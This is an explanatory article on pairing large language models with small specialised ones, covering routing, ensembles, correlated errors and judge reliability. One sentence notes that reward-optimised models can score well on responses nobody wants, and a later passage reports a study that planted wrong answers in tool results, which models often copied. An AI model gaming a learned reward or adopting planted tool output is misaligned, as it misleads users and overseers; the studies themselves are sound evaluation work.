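# Combining large language models with smaller specialised models: dividing the work, exchanging criticism, and how errors spread or get corrected

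## Why pair a large model with a small specialised one

Builders pair a large language model with a smaller specialised one to save money, to keep private data on their own machines, or to get better answers than either model gives alone. The large model is general-purpose and expensive to run, and its users can often reach it only through an online interface that hides its internals. The small model's owner has trained it further for one task, subject or role. One model may answer the easy cases and leave the hard ones to the other, or it may advise the other, criticise its drafts or supply its training examples. Getting better answers is the hardest of the three goals, because a second model can correct only the mistakes that it does not also make.

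### What a language model computes

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "So long and thanks for" and, to keep the sum small, only four candidate words. The network produces a raw score for each: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax turns scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total:

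p(word) = e^score(word) / (sum of e^score over all candidate words)

That gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write text, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation.

Labelling works the same way. When a model is asked whether a review is favourable, the system compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token and picks the more probable one. The gap between the two probabilities also gives a rough signal of doubt, and many paired systems use a signal like this to decide when to call the second model. The signal is only rough because a probability measures how strongly the model's training favours a label, and a model can give the wrong label a probability of 0.95.

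### How training changes it

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. During pretraining, the network predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. In the example above, the penalty is about 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and about 2.53 if it continues with "that". The training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty.

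Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers or medical notes with their correct codes, and this changes the model's weights. A prompt changes only the text on which the model conditions its predictions, even when it is long and full of worked examples. For pure labelling, builders often fine-tune an encoder, such as BERT (released in 2018), which turns its input into lists of numbers and does not generate text. Fine-tuning teaches the encoder to map those numbers to a label.

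Unlike this kind of fine-tuning, training on rewards doesn't need someone to supply the right response, only a way to score the model's responses. Lambert (2026) describes the steps in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. The model generates complete responses to a batch of prompts, a scorer rates them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The scorer may be another model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. It gives each response a number r, and the probability that people prefer A to B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. No learned scorer is needed when a program can check the outcome directly, such as whether a maths answer is right or code passes its tests.

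With a learned scorer, training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. The penalty matters because the learned score only approximates what people want, and a model optimised too strongly for it can score well on responses nobody would choose. The reward also applies to a whole response, so it does not show which sentence was responsible. This kind of training is useful for pairs of models because one model's score can depend on the other's work. A small model can write a hint, a large model can answer with the hint in its prompt, and the quality of that answer can be used to train the small model.

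### What each side brings

The large model can handle a wider range of tasks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey on Collaborative Mechanisms Between Large and Small Language Models* that large models can handle new tasks from a prompt alone and follow the logic of long texts, and that small models do worse on long documents, on reasoning with many steps and on subjects outside their training.

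The clearest advantage of a small model is that it takes fewer resources to run. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper, estimates that serving a model with 7 billion parameters takes between a tenth and a thirtieth of the time, energy and computation needed for one with 70 to 175 billion. Fine-tuning takes a few hours on a graphics processor, so an owner can correct a behaviour overnight. Speed matters most where a machine has to react immediately. Chen and colleagues say self-driving systems need responses within 50 milliseconds, while a typical call to a large model in the cloud takes more than 500, though they cite no measurement for either figure.

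The position paper also acknowledges that large models beat small ones of the same generation across a wide range of language tasks, even when the small models were trained from scratch for the task. Its reply concerns agents, programs in which a language model calls software tools to carry out a job. The code around an agent restricts a general model to a small part of its abilities, so a small model fine-tuned for that part should be enough. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, accepts this argument and makes small models the default in agents, reserving large ones for multi-step reasoning, safety-critical judgement and very long documents. The argument depends heavily on how narrow the task is. Medical coding, for example, has a narrow output, one entry from a fixed list, but its input can be anything a doctor types.

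Privacy is another reason to use a small model, and it would still apply if large models were free. *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two levels of protection. A small model on a local device can remove names and other identifying details before any text goes to the cloud. Under stricter rules, the small model does all the work on private data itself and takes only general knowledge or an outline from the large model.

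Pairing can also make up for what the large model lacks. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* that any single model underrepresents data, skills and people. Its training text goes out of date and omits private records, rare dialects and unwritten local customs. No single model leads at everything or reflects the values of all its users. The argument about skills relies on leaderboards from November 2024, where different models came top on different tests, and a stronger generation of models could overturn it. The argument about data should last longer, because a clinic's own records stay outside the training text however strong the next model is.

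Pairing a large model with a small specialised one avoids having to train the large model further on whatever it lacks. Feng et al. argue that frequent retraining is expensive, that private text should not go into such a model at all, and that tuning for one skill can damage others. Often the owner of the data cannot train the large model because they have no access to its weights.

"Large" and "small" are relative terms, and papers draw the line between them in very different places. Chen and colleagues define small as millions to a few hundred million parameters. *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* (2026) caps its "lightweight" models at 4 billion. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* calls a model small if it runs on a common consumer device fast enough to serve one user. In 2025, that included most models below 10 billion. In Wang and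 colleagues' table of systems, LLaMA-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, is the small partner of a 70-billion model in one row and the large model in another, where its partners include the older GPT-2-xl. One row lists it as both. A builder can learn more from the gap between the two partners, in cost and in what each has learned, than from either parameter count.

### Seven arrangements

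Ways of combining two models differ in which model acts first, what passes between them, which produces the final output, and whether a model receives anything back after doing its part. An adviser is a model that sends guidance in words, and the executor is the model that carries out the task. A critic is an adviser that gives guidance on work the executor has already done.

| Arrangement | Who acts first | What passes between the models | Who produces the final output | Does anything flow back? |
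|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | The cheaper model | The query, sometimes with the first answer | The last model to answer | No |
| Router | The router, before any model answers | Nothing; the query goes to one model | The chosen model | No, though some routers learn from later feedback |
| Ensemble | All models, side by side | Usually nothing; their answers meet in a combining rule | The rule, for example a vote | Usually no |
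| Adviser | The adviser | Guidance in words | The executor | Not during the answer; in training, a reward may |
| Critique and revision | The executor, with a draft | The draft one way, criticism the other | The executor | Yes, in every round |
| Chain of stages | The model at the first stage | Each stage's output, as the next stage's input | The model at the last stage | Only if a later check returns the work |
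| Distillation | The teacher, usually the large model | Training examples or token probabilities | The student, alone | Only if the student's errors steer the next examples |

A hypothetical clinic, for example, must attach a billing code to every consultation note. It has a classifier that runs on a computer in the building and gives a probability for each code. The classifier was fine-tuned on several years of notes coded by the clinic's own staff. The clinic also pays for access to a general model in the cloud, which has far broader medical knowledge but was not trained on the clinic's abbreviations or house rules.

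In a cascade, the classifier codes every note and passes to the large model those for which its highest probability is below a set threshold. With a router, a separate component uses the note's length, language and department to decide which model to send it to, before either has coded it. In an ensemble, both models code every note, and the clinic accepts the code when they agree and calls in a member of staff when they do not. When the classifier acts as an adviser, the clinic includes the classifier's two most likely codes in the large model's prompt, and the large model chooses the code.

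In critique and revision, the large model drafts a code, and the classifier might give that code a probability of 3 per cent and a higher one to another code. Because a classifier cannot write prose, a fixed template turns these numbers into a sentence, which the large model uses to reconsider its draft. A chain might use a second small model to remove names and dates, the large model to list the diagnoses in the cleaned note, and the classifier to turn that list into codes. In distillation, the large model codes a backlog of unlabelled notes, and the clinic trains the classifier on the results. The classifier then works alone.

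The choice affects privacy as well as accuracy. Without an anonymising step, the ensemble sends every note off site. The cascade sends only the doubtful ones, but those are likely to be the unusual cases, in which a patient may be easiest to recognise. Distillation sends the backlog once and nothing afterwards, but it also trains the classifier on the large model's mistakes.

### How the surveys sort existing systems

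Existing products and research systems cover most of the arrangements in the table. Chen and colleagues cite Apple's phones, which run a model of about 3 billion parameters locally and send complex requests to the cloud, and Google's Gboard keyboard, which uses the cloud only for harder language. Wang and colleagues list dozens of research systems. SuperICL puts a small model's predictions and confidence scores into a large model's prompt. In HuggingGPT, the large model plans the work and small models carry out the parts. ELM, a system for pathology reports, is the closest to the invented clinic. Several small clinical models vote, and GPT-4 verifies the result. ELM thus adds a verification stage to an ensemble, and such combinations are common.

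The surveys agree much less on terminology, and most of the disagreement is about cascades. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) defines routing as choosing a single model based on the query and cascading as escalating after a weak first answer, but then lists cascading as one of six kinds of routing. Chen and colleagues also classify cascading as routing, and place ensembles under "fusion". *RouterEval* (2025), a benchmark for routers, groups cascades with ensembles, even though it describes an ensemble as requiring every candidate model to run, which cascades are designed to avoid. *Collaborative Inference and Learning between Edge SLMs and Cloud LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) places routing under both the assignment of whole tasks and the division of tasks into parts.

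In another survey, Feng and colleagues classify methods by how much access to the models they need. Routing and cascading need only the ability to call a model, advice and criticism need an exchange of text, and deeper combinations need the raw token scores or the weights. This is probably the most practical classification for builders who can use their large model only through an API, since it shows which methods they can't use. Wang and colleagues' survey classifies methods by purpose: performance, cost, privacy or trustworthiness. These purposes overlap, so SynCID appears under both performance and cost. GateKeeper, in which a small model keeps the easy cases and defers the hard ones, is listed under cheaper fine-tuning rather than with the cascades.

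Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) use "ensemble" most broadly, in *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*. They call a router an "ensemble before inference" (inference means running a trained model) and a cascade an "ensemble after inference". A claim that ensembles save money could therefore be based on the cascades in their survey. A plain vote runs every model on every query, so it saves nothing over running one of them. They classify any system that gives its models distinct roles as "collaboration" and exclude it, which leaves out advisers, critics and most chains of stages.

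## Measuring whether the second model can correct the first

Suppose a builder gives the same 100 questions to a small specialist and a large model, and marks the answers against a key.

| | Large model right | Large model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 64 | 6 | 70 |
| Small model wrong | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Out of 100 questions, the small model gets 70 right and the large one 85. Both are right on 64, only the small model on 6, and only the large model on 21, so at least one is right on 91. That 91 per cent is the oracle ceiling, the score of a selector that always picks the right answer when either model gives it. Choosing between the two models' answers can therefore add at most 6 points to the large model's score, and it cannot correct the 9 questions that both get wrong.

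The two accuracies do not determine the ceiling. If the models failed independently, both would fail on 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5 per cent of the questions, and the ceiling would be 95.5 per cent. In the table they fail together twice as often as that. The correlation between their errors puts the excess into one number, which is 0 when errors are independent:

ρ = (0.09 − 0.30 × 0.15) / √(0.30 × 0.70 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 0.275

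The 6 points are also hard to gain. Exactly one model is right on 27 questions, and on 21 of those it is the large one. A selector that picks the right answer in 80 per cent of these cases, whichever model gave it, would gain 4.8 of the 6 questions that only the small model gets right and lose 4.2 of the 21 that only the large model gets right, for a net gain of 0.6. If the selector is right less than 78 per cent of the time (21 out of 27), using the large model alone gives better results.

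The same limit holds for any number of models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) sets this out, building on older work about combining classifiers. Let β be the share of questions that every model gets wrong. A router, vote or cascade that always outputs one of the models' answers can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions. It can therefore beat the best single model by at most that model's error rate minus β, which is 15 − 9 = 6 in the table. The limit does not cover methods that can produce a new answer, such as averaging two numbers or having a model rewrite a draft after criticism.

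### Voting and averaging

A vote needs at least three models, because two that disagree have no majority. If three models are each right 80 per cent of the time and fail independently, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If they always fail on the same questions, voting leaves accuracy at 80 per cent.

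Builders often check for shared errors by measuring the correlation between the errors of each pair of models, but this can be misleading with three or more models. Suppose that three models answer 100 yes-or-no questions, that each gets 20 wrong, and that each pair shares 4 errors, as independence predicts, so every pairwise correlation is zero. If every pair shares the same 4 errors, all three models fail on those questions and no other errors overlap, so the majority vote and the oracle ceiling are both 96 per cent. If each pair shares a different 4, every question is answered correctly by at least one model and the ceiling is 100 per cent, but two of the three models are wrong on 12 questions, so the vote scores only 88 per cent.

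Pairwise correlations can also understate how often real models all fail together. Chen ran 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition maths problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.1 per cent of the problems, but they all failed on 5.2 per cent. The 5.2 per cent is only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. However, the gap grew steadily as Chen added models to the pool, and it appeared again on programming problems.

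Averaging works differently from voting. If the true quantity is 100 and two models estimate 80 and 130, the average of 105 is closer than either. Errors in opposite directions cancel, which a vote between discrete answers cannot reproduce. Errors in the same direction remain. For N estimates with equal error variance σ² and correlation ρ between every pair, the variance of the average is

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

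Independent estimates would give σ²/N. Dividing σ² by the actual variance therefore gives the number of independent estimates that would do equally well:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured a correlation of 0.591 between single estimates by different models. At that correlation, 30 estimates are equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.591), or about 1.65 independent ones. Adding more estimates hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 / 0.591, or about 1.69.

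Their study used Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as the amount of coffee drunk at a conference. Fifteen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters gave 2.51 million answers to 529 such questions. The researchers measured each error in powers of ten and split it into the model's overall bias μ, an error that the model repeats every time it meets the same question, and a remainder that changes from one attempt to the next. If A is the variance of the repeated error across questions and B the variance of the remainder, the average of N attempts by one model has an expected squared error of

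μ² + A + B/N

Only the last term shrinks as N grows. For the median model, A made up 90.6 per cent of the variance, so averaging 30 attempts reduced the variance only as much as averaging 1.10 independent ones would. Averaging 30 attempts cut the error by 1.7 per cent. If the attempts had been unbiased on each question, averaging would have cut it by 74 to 79 per cent.

A mixture of five models of similar accuracy had 6.6 per cent less error than teams that each combined several attempts by one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič scored was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model. Among the five-model mixtures, the error closely followed the members' average accuracy (a correlation of 0.98) and had little to do with how correlated their errors were (−0.10). The researchers switched off extended reasoning and capped answers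 at 1,024 tokens, so frontier models with time to work through an estimate may behave differently.

### How often models share errors

When two models both get a question wrong, the oracle ceiling falls whether or not their answers match. Matching wrong answers do further harm because they can win a vote, and because a system that checks for disagreement won't detect the error.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how often models give the same wrong answer. It compares the recorded answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. When two models were both wrong on HELM, they chose the same option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On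 Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42.3 and 12.7 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even when their companies and architectures differed.

Random choice sets the baseline for agreement too low, though, because question writers design some wrong options to be tempting, and two unrelated models could both choose them. The cause matters little to someone building a system, since the second model doesn't correct the first if it chooses the same wrong option.

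A majority vote can fail to correct errors that models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 per cent, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

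Differences in model quality probably contributed to the weak vote, along with the correlated errors that Manrique and colleagues blame. The vote scored far above the 15 models' average of about 75 per cent, but it gave a model that scored 57.7 per cent the same weight as the best one. Chen tested all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models, and in most of them a majority vote did worse than the trio's best member. On average, the vote scored 10 points below that member on a hard benchmark and 2 points below on an easier mix.

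The oracle ceiling of 98.4 per cent is also less promising than it seems. With four options per question, at least one of 15 independent random guessers would be right 98.7 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). A ceiling from a large pool on a multiple-choice test therefore mostly measures luck. Chen showed this by asking the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without options. With options, at least one model got each question right. Without them, every model missed the same 10 questions, or 12.7 per cent. The five language models that graded the free-text answers may share errors, but there were also automatically graded maths and programming problems that no model solved.

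Builders would like to know which models fail differently before paying to test them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this from ordinary chat responses. They collected the responses of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a compression program. If C(x) is the compressed length of response x, and C(xy) that of two responses joined together, the distance between them is

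(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

The distance is small when one response helps the program to shorten the other. The researchers shuffled each response to estimate how much of the distance comes only from length and the mix of characters, then removed that part. Pairs of models with a larger remaining distance gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks in a separate set. The average rank correlation was −0.216 after the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning, so the remaining distance is a consistent but weak guide to shared wrong answers.

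The practical gain was also small. Under a majority vote, groups of five models chosen for this kind of diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 wrong and 71.6 right for other groups of equal accuracy. Tieman and Markou compared groups only with other groups, so these figures cannot show whether a well-chosen group beats its best member.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from general models trained on overlapping public text. A small specialised model trained on private records, such as a clinic's own coded notes, is less likely to fail on the same questions as a general model, but none of these studies tested such a pair.

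### Why a judge can miss the errors it shares

A model that checks another model's work has the same weakness. Suppose the large model in the table grades the small one by comparing answers, and the two give the same wrong answer on all 9 questions they both fail. The large model passes the 64 answers both models got right and the 9 that match its own mistakes, and it fails the 6 that only the small model got right. The small model's grade is 73 per cent, close to its true 70, even though 15 of the 100 marks are wrong. With the roles reversed, the small model also gives the large one 73 per cent, which is 12 points too low.

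When Kim and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key, the judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated than when they are independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Answers were marked against the majority label from 100 human annotators per item. On the main set of 1,000 items, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so by the formula above the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes. The panel scored 72.0 per cent and its best member 71.8. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

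Kohli calculated that nine independent judges of this quality would be right 99.99 per cent of the time when unanimous, but the real panel was right on only 90.9 per cent of its 319 unanimous items. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or using a standard algorithm to estimate each one's reliability, closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voting would achieve. People also disagree about some of the sentences counted as errors. But human annotators score 5.79 effective votes on the same measure, so ambiguity does not explain all of the overlap in the judges' errors.

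All of these studies needed an answer key. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, proposed a test that finds some shared errors without one. They consider two models that each judge whether a claim is true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

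p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The small model's error rate is 0.30 and the large model's is 0.15. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4.5 per cent of cases. The correlation of 0.275 adds another 4.5 percentage points, giving the 9 per cent of joint failures in the table. In 100 cases, the large model makes 15 errors and the small model is right on 6 of those, so disagreement would expose 40 per cent of the large model's errors.

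The test pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake, and we can detect it without knowing which claim is false. When two models both accept both claims, they share an error. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models see 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those pairs they also accept the true claim, so the test catches the error. In the other 4 they reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and the error can't be found without an answer key.

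The result is therefore a minimum. It is low for models that rarely contradict themselves, which builders would most like to use, because such models can still be wrong and the test then finds almost nothing. Gorbett and colleagues tried the test on 15 models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. On three of the datasets, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, they found that 8 to 37 per cent of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false. The test could certify only 2 to 11 per cent.

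They also tested the common advice to take the second model from a different family, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a truth judgement from a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With the other kind, shared acceptance rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Changing the family did little to reduce shared errors because about half of them came from the formula's p₁p₂ term, which depends only on accuracy.

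### Mixed models against the best model at equal cost

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known case for mixing models. In its method, several models answer a question, and another layer of models reads all the answers and writes new ones. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, where a GPT-4-based judge compares responses with a reference, a mixture of open models scored 65.1 per cent, while GPT-4 Omni alone scored 57.5 per cent.

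But the mixture calls many models, while a single model gets only one attempt. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of variety from that of extra attempts by giving the best model the same number of calls. Six different models, with one of the six also merging all the answers, scored 59.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0. Six answers from the strongest of the six, merged in the same way, scored 65.7, and a single attempt by that model scored 53.1. Combining answers improved on the single attempt in both cases, but the gain was about half as large when the answers came from different models. The comparison matches the number of calls but not their price, so the costs are only roughly equal.

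Their second experiment is more relevant here because it combined a general 7-billion-parameter model with two small specialists, one for maths and one for code. The researchers tried 13 mixtures of six answers. On each of three benchmarks, six answers from the right specialist beat every mixture. Mixing won only when they pooled the three benchmarks and used six answers from the model that was best on average as the baseline. Two mixtures beat that baseline, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. Choosing the right specialist for each benchmark would have beaten it by about 3 points. This suggests that specialists are more useful when the system can pick the right one for a question than when it blends their answers.

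The case for mixing models is stronger when they are equally good. Chen took six models with accuracies between 74 and 86.5 per cent and compared three answers from different models with three from the best one. The error correlation was 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between answers from different models. By the effective-number formula, three answers are worth about 1.15 independent answers when they come from one model and 1.63 when they come from different models. The mixed answers were more accurate by 2.7 points on average, and were more accurate in all 60 random divisions of the data. On maths problems, where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2 points and not statistically significant. Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off between quality and variety across their experiments. Both improved the result, but quality had the larger effect.

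Developers of commercial systems now report higher scores for combined models than for any single model, so their baselines are worth checking. vLLM's *Micro-Agent*, a report from an open-source project for serving models, describes a router that turns one request into several model calls and merges the results. In its scorecard, the combined system scores 92.6 on a coding benchmark, against 90.7 for the best single model listed, and 96.0 on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, against 94.3. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so the lead there is three or four answers.

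On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the lead looks larger, at 50.0 against 45.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That row leaves out Claude Opus 4.8, although the coding row includes it. According to Vellum, which makes tools for building AI applications, Anthropic reported 49.8 for Opus 4.8 without tools. The independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) also ranked Opus 4.8 first on the test in May. If vLLM ran the test without tools too, as its figure for GPT-5.5 suggests, the lead shrinks from 5 points to 0.2. The report does not give the number of calls, their cost, or a result for repeated attempts by the best model. Its authors also say they designed a separate procedure for each benchmark, which may favour the combined system on those tests.

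The scorecard also lists Fugu, a commercial system from Sakana AI in which a trained model assigns work to several frontier models. Its larger version, Fugu Ultra, matches the 50.0 on Humanity's Last Exam. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) says this version uses more models and takes longer to respond. The product announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, takes all the competing scores from the companies that make those models, so it does not compare the systems at equal cost either. It does give a reasonable argument for mixing models when the best one is unavailable, because Sakana AI says Fugu Ultra performs on a par with Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, two Anthropic models that it could not include because they were not publicly accessible.

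*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* estimates that a small model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much to run as a large one. At that ratio, adding a small specialist raises the running cost by 3 to 10 per cent, while a second attempt by the large model doubles it. The specialist can therefore be worth adding even if it corrects fewer errors than a second attempt would. Fine-tuning and maintaining it also cost money, however, and at low volumes those costs may outweigh the saving.

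### What to measure before building

The builder first needs a set of questions from the work the system will do, in the format it will use, with answers that someone has checked. None of them should have been in the small model's training data. The clinic from the previous section could use notes that its staff coded after the classifier's training data was collected. Running both models on these notes fills in the four cells of the table. The builder should also record whether the models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

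A hundred questions are too few for a close decision. If the small model is right and the large one is wrong on 6 out of 100 questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 2 to 13 per cent. With 60 out of 1,000, it runs from about 5 to 8 per cent.

Questions that both models get wrong are worth reading by hand, because faults in the test are concentrated among them. Manrique and colleagues found that, of the five Colombian questions all 15 models missed, one depended on a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous and one concerned a contested point of legal doctrine. Correcting such questions can change the ceiling more than changing the model would.

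The corrected table may be enough to show that a second model is not worth adding. Chen suggests taking the lower confidence limit for the share of questions that every model fails and using it to calculate the largest gain any selection method could deliver. For 9 failures in 100, that limit is about 4 per cent, so a large model with 85 per cent accuracy could gain at most 11 points. If even that gain would not justify the second model, there is no reason to build a router or a cascade.

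If the possible gain is large enough, the next test is to spend the same money on the large model alone, through repeated attempts or longer reasoning, and count how many of its errors disappear. The builder also needs to know whether a signal available when answering, such as the small model's confidence, can separate the questions only the small model gets right from those only the large model gets right. In the example, that signal has to be right more than 78 per cent of the time, and the builder should test it on questions not used to choose it.

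Without an answer key, pairs of opposite claims can give a minimum for the errors the two models share, as long as someone checks that exactly one claim in each pair is true. A low minimum doesn't show that the models share few errors, because the method misses consistent errors. All these measurements apply only to the two models tested. A better large model may correct its old errors and leave the small one with nothing to add, so the builder needs to fill in the table again after every upgrade.

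## Deciding which model leads and which assists

If measurements suggest that a second model could help, the builder must decide which of the two runs the task. The small specialist can pass its label to a large model, which then answers. A leading model, large or small, can split the task and delegate the parts. Or a small model can do the work and query a large one for advice when needed.

| | Specialist's label as evidence | Leader and workers | Small executor, large adviser |
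|---|---|---|---|
| What the assisting model sees | The case | The leader's instructions and whatever files go with them | The full record of the work so far |
| What it returns | A label with a confidence score, or a shortlist | A finished part, or a summary of one | A short plan or correction |
| Who decides when to call it | Usually a fixed program | The leader | The executor |
| Who produces the final output | The large model | Usually the leader | The small executor |

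### The specialist's label as evidence

In the simplest version, as in the clinic example, a short program copies the specialist's label and confidence score into the large model's prompt. *Small Models are Valuable Plug-ins for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced this method as SuperICL. Builders often adapted large models by putting worked examples in the prompt, but a prompt has room for only a few, and the results varied with the choice and order of examples. When a small model is fine-tuned on the whole training set, its label conveys some of the information in the examples left out of the prompt, so the choice of examples matters less. Wang and colleagues list a successor that uses several small models at once.

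Ma and colleagues, also in 2023, used a small model as a filter for extracting facts from text. It labelled the easy cases itself and, for the hard ones, produced a shortlist of labels for a large model to rank. The large model can't recover a label that the small model left off the shortlist.

Whether the specialist's label helps depends on how often the large model adopts it when it is wrong. In the previous section's example of 100 questions, only the small model was right on 6 and only the large one on 21. Even if the large model adopts all 6 of those correct labels, its accuracy improves only if it adopts fewer than 6 of the 21 wrong ones, which is under 29 per cent. If it copies every label, its accuracy drops from 85 to 70 per cent, which the small model would achieve alone.

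Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, found that a language-model agent almost always copied the label given by a specialist model. The specialist was a graph neural network, a model that classifies items partly by the links between them. It sorted research papers into 40 subjects using a network of 169,000 papers and their citations. The agent, which had 7 billion parameters, could call the specialist for a label with a confidence score, and separately for a score that flags papers the specialist has probably got wrong. The agent's final answer matched the specialist's label 97.6 to 99.2 per cent of the time. In 83 per cent of cases, the agent made a single call for the label and never requested the warning score.

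Much of that copying was sensible, since the agent alone was right on 16 to 42 per cent of papers, depending on the group, and the specialist on 30 to 71 per cent. But the agent with the specialist did worse than it could have on papers whose neighbours in the network mostly shared their subject. It stayed at 71 per cent there, while an agent that looked up the neighbours' known subjects scored 81. Picking the best available answer for every paper would have given 93. Wang and Vemuri tried to predict when to distrust the specialist, using its confidence, the neighbours' agreement and two similar signals. They estimated that these signals could recover at most about a third of the possible gain over all papers.

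The prompt told the agent to consult its tools before answering, which probably encouraged it to defer, and 7 billion parameters is small for a leading model in 2026. Larger models also copy errors from their tools, though less consistently. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the tool results given to 14 models. When search results contained a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, the models repeated it 68.0 per cent of the time. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they switched to the wrong answer 56.4 per cent of the time. With wrong results from a calculator program, they switched 33.5 per cent of the time. Both switching rates are above the 29 per cent break-even point in the example. A smaller search test of four frontier models, including Claude Opus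 4.8 and GPT-5.4, gave rates of 33.3 to 40.0 per cent.

The models overruled the tool most reliably when they had some way of checking it. When the search results gave an unrelated value, such as "11" as the name of the chancellor, adoption fell to 12.6 per cent. It was also lower for facts that never change than for recent ones, and lower for addition than for logarithms. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that first judged which of their peers had been reliable and then answered. Nearly all of them lost accuracy sharply when they trusted the wrong peer. GPT-5-mini lost less, and the researchers think this is because it can check answers for itself. This is a problem for builders, who most want the specialist's label on cases the large model can't judge alone.

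Some measures reduce the copying. Yang and colleagues found that telling models to verify tool results made them adopt fewer wrong ones from each of the three tools tested, with little loss of accuracy when the results were right. Marking a search result as low in reliability also made every model they tested less likely to adopt it. A clinic could therefore tell the large model how often the classifier has been right on this kind of note. The classifier's raw confidence may not be enough, since Wang and Vemuri's agent received a confidence score with the label and copied the label anyway.

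The builder can also withhold the small model's label from the large model at first. Han, Gao and colleagues (2025) do this in *Uncertainty-Aware Collaborative System of Large and Small Models for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, where the task is to judge the mood of video clips. The small model scores every clip and keeps the ones it is confident about. The large model then judges the rest. Its answer stands if it is confident, or if both models put the clip on the same side, positive or negative. Otherwise, a second prompt shows it both earlier predictions. The builder can then compare the large model's two answers and count how often seeing the label helped. The weak point is accepting agreement between two unsure models, because models that are both wrong often give the same wrong answer.

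### A leader that delegates

A leader reads the whole request, writes instructions for one part of it and picks a worker. The worker does that part and returns a result, which goes into the leader's context. The leader then delegates the next part or writes the final answer.

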